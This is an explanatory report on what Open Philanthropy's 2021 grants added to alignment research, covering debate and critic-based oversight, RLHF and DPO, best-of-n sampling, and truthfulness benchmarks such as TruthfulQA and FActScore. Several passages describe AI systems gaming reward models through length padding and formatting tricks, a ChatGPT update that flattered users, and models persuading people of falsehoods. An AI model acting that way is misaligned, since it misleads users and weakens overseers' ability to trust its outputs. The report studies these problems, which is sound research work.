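### Is the back-and-forth necessary?

Later experiments with models suggest that seeing a case for each answer helps a judge more than a longer argument does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with showing the judge two separate consultants, one for each answer. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with two consultants. On harder questions, debate had a small advantage, 65.7% to 62.0%. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after two.

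Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with code and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so the method that worked was much closer to OpenAI's critics than to a courtroom-style debate.

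Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks its criticism. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. The experiment didn't test whether a longer exchange would help during training, when the prospect of a rebuttal might discourage a model from lying.

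It is also unclear how well these techniques will work on stronger systems. Joshua Engels and others compared four kinds of oversight in 2025. For a given gap in strength between supervisor and system, debate did best, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger.

Most people who use AI have neither a critic nor an opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, although an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to be wrong half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well people resist false arguments from language models. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. People who were confident of the truth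 were harder to mislead, but only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general.

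## What did the grants add to training on human preferences?

The grants mostly helped researchers understand what RLHF actually rewards, and led to some ways of improving it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already shown how to train useful assistants with it by the end of 2022, when the recipients were just getting started. One recipient co-wrote the influential paper that introduced Direct Preference Optimization, but its acknowledgements don't mention Open Philanthropy.

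### How RLHF works in practice

When people compare two answers to a prompt x, most developers assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2.2 has about a 90% chance. The reward model computes the score, r, and training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

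The developer then trains the language model π to give answers that maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and π_ref is a copy of the model made before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for differing from that copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers have usually done this training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step.

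*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model near the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense.

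### What OpenAI and Anthropic had shown

OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in March 2022, a month before the grants' official award date. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers, then used the labelers' rankings of the model's own answers for RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Preference training therefore improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in size did, though InstructGPT still made simple mistakes.

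In December 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI reduced the need for human raters. Rafailov and colleagues summarize this line of work as using a model already trained on human feedback to produce more preference data about a quality such as harmlessness, while people write only the guidance it follows when judging.

The grant recipients worked on smaller models and studied what the training rewarded, whether it could be simplified, and whether feedback could come from sources other than paid raters.

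### How much of the improvement is length?

Researchers, including Mohit Iyyer, another recipient in the human feedback group, had often noticed that RLHF makes answers longer. Most had dismissed the extra length as a side effect. Greg Durrett's group at the University of Texas at Austin tested how much of RLHF's apparent success it could explain.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Llama 7B on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores before and after RLHF within each bin. If the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, scores within bins would have risen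 about as much as the average score across all answers.

The researchers also tried RLHF with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1| in place of a reward model. This formula gives the highest score to any answer exactly L tokens long, regardless of its content. A simulated panel of raters, built from OpenAI's models, compared the resulting answers with those from the model before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
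|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from preferences, but longer answers didn't fully explain the improvement. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens, barely more than before, and still won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave 141 tokens and no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages repetitive padding, so a model that has to write more learns to be more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win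 rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The simulated raters may also favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt asked only which summary was better. The experiment's results may therefore reflect the behavior of automated judges as much as the effects of RLHF. Either way, a win rate from such a judge is weak evidence that a model has become more helpful.

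Much of the problem came from the reward models. People preferred the longer answer only 56–63% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.55 or higher on all three datasets. No remedy worked on every dataset. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where answers fell to 148 tokens and beat those from normal RLHF 57% of the time, but on WebGPT it left a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance.

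The paper's acknowledgements credit a grant from Open Philanthropy, an NSF award, and gifts from Salesforce and Amazon. It is a good example of what a university can add after a company has made a training method popular, since the company has less reason to publish evidence that its method partly rewards verbosity.

### Combining several rewards

Another weakness of reward scores is that they keep rising after an answer is already good enough. Victor Veitch's group at the University of Chicago worked on this problem in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of two answers that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With β = 1, ordinary RLHF still multiplies the odds of giving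 the second answer rather than the first by about 10.

They replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference, so it levels off once an answer is very likely to win. In the example, the odds change by a factor of only 1.01.

Taking logarithms also gives a sensible way to combine goals. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the ordinary rewards gives both answers the same total, because the second answer's high reward for harmlessness makes up for its low reward for helpfulness. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second. This assumes that, for a given answer,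 whether it is judged helpful is independent of whether it is judged harmless.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed rewards produced higher win rates than ordinary rewards for the same amount of drift. With them, the model also relied less on tricks that raise reward-model scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. Language models judged the answers, so the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

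The paper's acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy and the US Office of Naval Research. The first author did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind, where Veitch also had a position, and most of the other authors worked at Google. The grant may have paid for some of the researchers' time, but the project depended heavily on Google.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. If there are no ties, the reward model scores that answer above a single ordinary answer with probability n/(n + 1). With n = 4 this is 80%, but every reply takes four times as much computation to generate. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if users'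 preferences change, the developer needs to update only the reward model.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the best, is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a particular transformation of the reward. It also showed that best-of-n gives the best possible trade-off between beating the original model and staying close to it. The paper's BoNBoN method trains a model to imitate the best of n answers, so that it needs to write only one.

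Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the same idea in *BOND*, which also trains a model to reproduce best-of-n results with a single answer. *TreeBoN* (2024) cites the two methods together. Someone would therefore probably have found the technique without Veitch's group, though the group's theoretical analysis is a separate contribution.

Researchers are still working out the theory of best-of-n. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, a common formula for how far best-of-n drifts from the original model, is only an upper limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) re-examines when best-of-n is optimal.

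### Direct Preference Optimization and the problem of credit

PPO is hard to run because the model must keep writing new answers during training, a second network must score them, and the process is often unstable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither the second network nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in May 2023. Chelsea Finn, the only grant recipient in the "Other" category, was one of the senior authors.

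They started from a known result. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Any language model therefore implies a set of rewards, and a developer can fit those directly to people's choices. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

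−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 4% and 2%, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. With β = 1, σ gives 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53% and a loss of 0.63, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to fit the same choice.

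Each pair pushes the model in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice. In the example, with β = 1, that probability falls from 50% to 20%. Without this weighting, the model's writing could become incoherent.

GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on conversation was weaker because the publicly available PPO model that the researchers tried was no better than a base model. They compared DPO with the best of 128 answers instead, and it did about as well. The largest model they trained had 6 billion parameters, so it wasn't yet clear whether the method would work on much larger ones.

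DPO became popular anyway, and Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. By 2025 there was enough research on DPO to warrant *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a section on it. Both emphasize that DPO is simpler than RLHF. That matters especially to universities, which can train on an existing set of preferences without running several networks together. But DPO has some of the same faults as RLHF. Singhal and colleagues report that it also makes answers longer.

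The acknowledgements thank:

- the Knight-Hennessy Graduate Fellowship, for funding Eric Mitchell
- the Stanford Accelerator for Learning and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, for a seed grant on generative AI and learning
- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, for some of the computing
- the US Office of Naval Research, for a grant

The DPO paper's acknowledgements also list Finn and Christopher Manning as fellows of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Since the acknowledgements include a seed grant and donated computing, they would probably have included Open Philanthropy if it had paid for the work. DPO therefore came from a group that Open Philanthropy funded, but the paper does not credit that funding. The grant may have freed other money in Finn's laboratory, but the same could be true of almost anything the laboratory published, including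 its later work on factuality. Counting DPO as a success of the 2021 call would make the call look much better than the evidence supports.

Good Ventures lists Faramarz Fekri of Georgia Tech under human feedback, but no well-known paper on the subject clearly resulted from the grant.

### Learning from people who use the system

Yoav Artzi's group at Cornell tried to replace paid raters with a system's own users. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes a game in which a person and a software agent collect matching cards in a simulated world. The person types instructions and can press a button to approve or disapprove while watching the agent carry them out. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent on this feedback and put it back into play.

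Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this might have come from people learning to give easier instructions, so the researchers randomly assigned players to either the original agent or the final one. The original agent now scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%, so people's adaptation explained only about a fifth of the improvement. The feedback was about as useful as the same amount of data from people playing with each other, which costs more to collect.

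In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (2023), Gao, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to a system that answers questions by picking out a passage of text. In one experiment, they retrained the system nine times, using only 200 examples each round.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) went a step further by inferring feedback from conversations instead of asking for it. People described three to five abstract shapes, and a model had to pick them out from a set of ten. After each round of games, a copy of the original model reread the conversations and judged from people's next replies whether they were satisfied. Replies such as "good" or a move to the next shape counted as approval, and "try again" did not. The copy could do this even though the original model was bad at the game, because recognizing frustration is easier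 than recognizing the right shape. Fewer than 10% of the replies it labeled as approval came from dissatisfied people.

After six rounds of retraining, the model won 82% of its games, up from 31%. The original model won 33% when it was tested again at the end, so almost none of the improvement came from people adapting to the model. Pairs of people won every game. The best version learned only from approval, but disapproval had helped in the card game, so it isn't clear how a system should use disapproval.

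The card-game and shape-game papers both acknowledge a gift from Open Philanthropy, probably the award to Artzi under the 2021 call, and support from several other funders. The papers show that feedback can be much cheaper, but they don't address the main problem in Cotra's brief. The players knew exactly what they wanted and could see whether they had got it, whereas someone who asks for medical advice may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

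Chen and colleagues also warn that their model probably lost some of its other abilities as it specialized in the game, and that malicious users could teach such a system harmful behavior. Feedback from ordinary users can also cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter people, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

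### Problems that better training may not solve

Two recipients, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, co-wrote the 32-author survey by Casper and colleagues. It divides the problems with RLHF into those that better versions of the method could address, such as careless or unrepresentative raters, and those that would require a different method. Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary is not sharp.

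One of the problems they consider fundamental is that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose answer A is always worth 1 to a rater. Answer B is worth 10, but the rater recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise sees it as worthless. The rater will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average rating is 4.

Raters also disagree. In three company studies that the survey cites, they agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63–77% of the time. Training a single reward model on their ratings treats this disagreement as noise and tends to favor the majority's preferences. Raters can also miss serious errors even with unlimited time. In one OpenAI study, they missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

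Much of this resembles the four failures that Beckstead and Bergal described in 2021. But by 2023 the survey could cite assistants that millions of people used and that still invented facts and told users what they wanted to hear. DPO has the same problems because it learns from the same comparisons. Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois found that further fine-tuning can remove safeguards added by RLHF, so training a model well once doesn't guarantee that it stays safe.

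In their survey, Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways, and ask companies to disclose more about how they use it. Lambert cites the survey in a 2025 book on RLHF, so researchers learning the subject still come across it.

### Feedback from stronger models

RLHF is still in use, and in 2025 Sessa and colleagues called it a key driver of quality and safety in leading models. But human comparisons now supply less of the training signal than they did in 2022. For mathematics and computer code, developers often use a program to check answers and reward the ones that pass. For work that no program can check, they increasingly use another model as the judge.

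*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes one way to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to write better plans for alignment experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote detailed comments on a limited number of plans, and these comments guided a copy of Haiku 4.5 that did the routine scoring. The researchers consider it impractical to have Opus 4.5 score every plan in ordinary training.

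Written comments carry far more information than a choice between two answers, and Cotra had suggested using helper models to improve human judgements. But in this experiment, Opus 4.5 replaces the human expert. The researchers measure success by how close the cheaper training comes to what training on Opus 4.5's own scores would have achieved, so a mistake that Opus 4.5 consistently makes would count as correct.

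## Did the truthfulness tests and training methods last?

Several of the tests lasted, but the 2021 call contributed little to the best-known ones. Good Ventures' latest list has more names under truthful and honest AI than under any other research direction, but the two most influential tests in this area are TruthfulQA, which came out before the call, and FActScore, whose acknowledgements list other funders. It is harder to tell whether the training methods lasted, because companies rarely publish exactly how they train their products.

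In the brief, Evans separated two reasons why a language model says false things. It may not have learned its training text well enough and so makes something up, which researchers usually call hallucination. Or it may have learned the text very well and repeat a mistake that is common in it, which Evans calls an imitative falsehood. A bigger model should hallucinate less, but it might repeat popular mistakes more.

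### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) posted *TruthfulQA*, a test of imitative falsehoods (false answers that models learn from human text), a month before the call opened. Evans then cited it in the brief as an example of measuring how truthfulness changes with model size.

TruthfulQA tests models with questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers tried their questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model first. A model that always says "No comment" gets a perfect score for truthfulness, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

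GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, even with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. A person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which GPT-3 gave to 21% of the questions and the person gave to 87%.

More surprisingly, the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a description of what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had good evidence that this pattern was not an accident of choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they had not used to choose questions, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rephrasing the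 original questions made little difference.

The trend has since disappeared. In *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post, Evans and colleagues reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Even models without fine-tuning seemed to improve as they got larger.

### Passing without reading the questions

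TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which many researchers adopted because it is easier to score. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could in theory get 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. For example, two of the four options for a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" are that it is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. In practice, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 67% by applying the rules, compared with 22% for guessing.

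Evans and colleagues responded with a version of the test that offers one true and one false answer, matched for length and style where possible. They found that models scored very similarly on both versions, which suggests that earlier results hadn't depended much on the trick. They also pointed out that nearly all models did better with two options than with five or six, but this is weaker evidence because guessing is more likely to succeed with two options.

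The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on pairs of answers without the questions, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* partly explains why, reporting that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This doesn't mean that ordinary models use such shortcuts when they can see the question. But a developer who trains on the dataset could raise a model's score without making the model more truthful.

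*Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. Scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with general ability. Evans and colleagues replied that a model needs both background knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth, and that fine-tuning appears to improve the second. At the same level of general ability, chat models score well above models that have only learned to predict text. This is a reasonable defence of TruthfulQA's past usefulness, since developers may have used questions like these to make their models more truthful. It gives less support for using the test to compare current models, which have all had such training.

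TruthfulQA has lasted, since researchers outside the original group still use it and study its faults. But it didn't result from the call. Lin and colleagues acknowledge OpenAI for access to its models and don't mention Open Philanthropy.

### How people judge long answers

TruthfulQA's answers are usually a sentence long, but people often ask language models for several paragraphs. Before the call, Mohit Iyyer's group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, had studied why longer answers are difficult to judge. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer interviewed the people who had rated answers for them, mostly computer science students. The raters found the answers long and often didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether they were correct. They suggested asking experts.

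In the group's next study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers and explain their choices, collecting 260 judgements. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular answers from Reddit 62% of the time. The exception was history, where they chose the human answer in about three-quarters of comparisons.

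Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from the crowdworkers who had rated OpenAI's WebGPT, though the two groups had judged different questions. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Crowdworkers cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific, which takes no expertise to check. A model trained on non-experts' preferences may learn to meet the standards they can apply.

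No automatic score was a good substitute for the experts. The best one matched their choices 69% of the time, compared with 68% for always picking the longer answer. Experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. The later benchmark *LFQA-E* (2024) follows Xu and colleagues in focusing on whether long answers are accurate and complete.

Iyyer and Song acknowledge funding from the NSF for this study, but not from Open Philanthropy. Evans had cited the group's 2021 paper in the brief, so the group was already working on the problem when the call opened.

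### Scoring one fact at a time

The group's most influential work on truthfulness was *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration led from the University of Washington. It splits a long answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information ("atomic facts") and calculates the share that a trusted source supports.

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes." This contains three atomic facts:

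- She was born in Warsaw. Wikipedia supports this.
- She was born in 1867. Wikipedia supports this.
- She won three Nobel Prizes. Wikipedia doesn't support this, because she won two.

The sentence scores 2/3, or 66.7%. A stricter method that marks whole sentences right or wrong would give it zero, the same as a sentence with nothing right in it. A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer.

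Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. The last column below shows what each system would score if refusals counted as zero.

| System | Prompts answered | FActScore | With refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity, which searches the web | 90.7% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

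About half of ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT came from declining to answer. Declining may be the right thing to do, but a reader who saw only the FActScore would think ChatGPT was the full 16 points more accurate. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity's citations were little help in finding its mistakes, since 36% of its supported sentences had a citation and so did 38% of its unsupported sentences.

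Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. One language model splits the text into facts, a search tool finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model judges whether they support each fact. With the best setup for each system being scored, the automatic score was within two percentage points of the human one. Some of this accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. The setup with the most accurate average scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was worse at judging individual facts than one that overestimated their scores. This doesn't matter much for ranking models, but it is a problem for anyone using the score to decide which individual answers to reward.

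FActScore also works best for biographies, which consist mostly of plain facts that Wikipedia covers. Iyyer's group addressed this in *VERISCORE* (2024), which Song and Kim wrote with Iyyer. It skips claims that nobody could verify, checks the others with Google Search, and rewards completeness as well as accuracy:

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

N is the number of claims in an answer, S is the number that the search results support, and K is the number expected for that kind of question, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 20 claims, 13 of them supported, gets P = 65%, R = 50% and a final score of 57%. One with only 10 claims, all supported, gets 56%, slightly less than the longer answer with its seven unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours longer answers, the same bias that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models.

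A claim that VeriScore marks as unsupported isn't always false. Short search results often lack the information needed to check a complicated claim, and experts might be able to confirm some of the rejected claims.

These methods were still in use in 2025 and 2026. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model made about 80% fewer factual errors than its predecessor o3 on FActScore's prompts and on LongFact, a similar test from Google DeepMind. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which proposes a way to make long answers more accurate, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims. *ElementCheck* (2026), a newer scoring method, cites both FActScore and VeriScore.

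Google DeepMind's SAFE, released with LongFact in 2024, also splits answers into single facts but checks them with Google Search. It has a wider range than the original FActScore but hasn't fully replaced it, and *FactAlign* (2024) used both to evaluate a training method. VeriScore borrowed its formula from the Google researchers. In this case, university and company researchers built on each other's work.

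None of this work is credited to the call. The FActScore paper acknowledges the NSF, the US Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Allen Institute for AI, among others. VeriScore and its faster successor, *VeriFastScore* (2025), acknowledge only the NSF as a funder. Good Ventures lists Iyyer's grant under human feedback, so Open Philanthropy may have meant it for other work.

### Facts that appear rarely

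Colin Raffel, then at the University of North Carolina, studied why models get facts wrong. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng, Raffel and colleagues (2022) counted how often the information needed to answer a trivia question appeared in a model's training text. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Only about 60% of these documents had relevant information, but over millions of documents that was enough to reveal a pattern.

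BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained two models, one on a standard collection of web text and the other on the same collection without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is strong evidence that repetition itself helps a model learn a fact.

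If the trend continued, a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well. Kandpal and colleagues thought letting models look things up was more promising, and found that it helped most with rare facts. Evans had also expected truthful models to need retrieval. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) confirmed the basic pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were less accurate about obscure subjects than about well-known ones.

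Raffel's group also tested whether models stay faithful to a text they are given. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) gave models a news article with an accurate summary and an inaccurate one, and measured which summary the article made more likely according to the model. BLOOM favoured the accurate summary 72.4% of the time. This fell to 9.6% when the inaccurate summary consisted of sentences copied from the article, so the model apparently responded more to familiar wording than to meaning. The method requires a model's exact probabilities for a given text, which companies often don't disclose, so it is less useful for testing commercial products.

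Both papers came out in November 2022, seven months after the award date, and both acknowledge a single NSF grant. The study of rare facts has had more influence, and its central finding helps explain the results of company tests two years later.

### Why models guess

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer, and OpenAI looked for questions that its own models got wrong. Most of the questions cover obscure facts rather than the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined to answer 35%. GPT-4o ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet by correct answers, although it gave far more wrong ones.

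In September 2025, Adam Kalai and others at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that this kind of ranking is one reason models hallucinate. The first part of their argument concerns training to predict text. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model trained on only one mention of such a fact can't reliably distinguish it from a plausible alternative. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This gives a theoretical reason for what Raffel's group had observed.

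Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen level of confidence, and telling models this in advance. The other scores stay the same. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6. A model therefore does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds t.

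OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer just over half. Training can therefore greatly reduce false statements without adding knowledge, which is close to what Evans hoped for in 2021.

Models have also become better at answering factual questions. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a smaller, corrected version of SimpleQA. Google hasn't disclosed the model's size, but it is very unlikely to have a quadrillion parameters, so better data and training have probably produced much of the improvement that Kandpal and colleagues thought would require enormous models.

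### Training models to know their limits

Grant recipients had worked on similar ideas before OpenAI published this account. Good Ventures doesn't disclose which projects the grants funded, so it is safest to treat the following work as output of the funded groups.

Chelsea Finn's group at Stanford found in 2023 that the confidence chat models state in words often matches their accuracy better than the probabilities they assign to their answers. Asking models to state their confidence often cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about half. Later that year, the group used fact-checking to train a model. It sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into claims, and scored the claims either against Wikipedia with FActScore or by how consistently the model repeated them. It then used Direct Preference Optimization to train the model to prefer the more accurate answer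 in each pair, so no human had to compare answers. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B.

This is probably the most practical training result from any recipient in this area, because it makes factual accuracy easy to use as a training signal. FactAlign and others have since pursued the same goal. But the version that relies on consistency can reinforce mistakes that a model makes every time, such as popular misconceptions.

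In 2024 Neil Band and others in Tatsunori Hashimoto's group at Stanford trained Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance", in longer texts. They first had the model write many answers to a prompt and combine them into one, with the stated confidence in each claim reflecting how often it appeared. They then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that helped a simulated reader make accurate, well-calibrated predictions about related questions. This is very close to the method Evans had suggested, including the use of percentages. It also has a better aim than most calibration research, since the practical goal is for the reader to end up with the right degree of confidence. The idea remains relevant, although popular assistants still rarely give percentages unless asked.

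In 2024 David Blei's group at Columbia, including Andrew Jesson, published a statistical method for estimating how often a model will hallucinate on a task it has learned from examples in its prompt. The method needs only the model's own generated examples and their probabilities, but its estimates can be misleading if those probabilities are poor.

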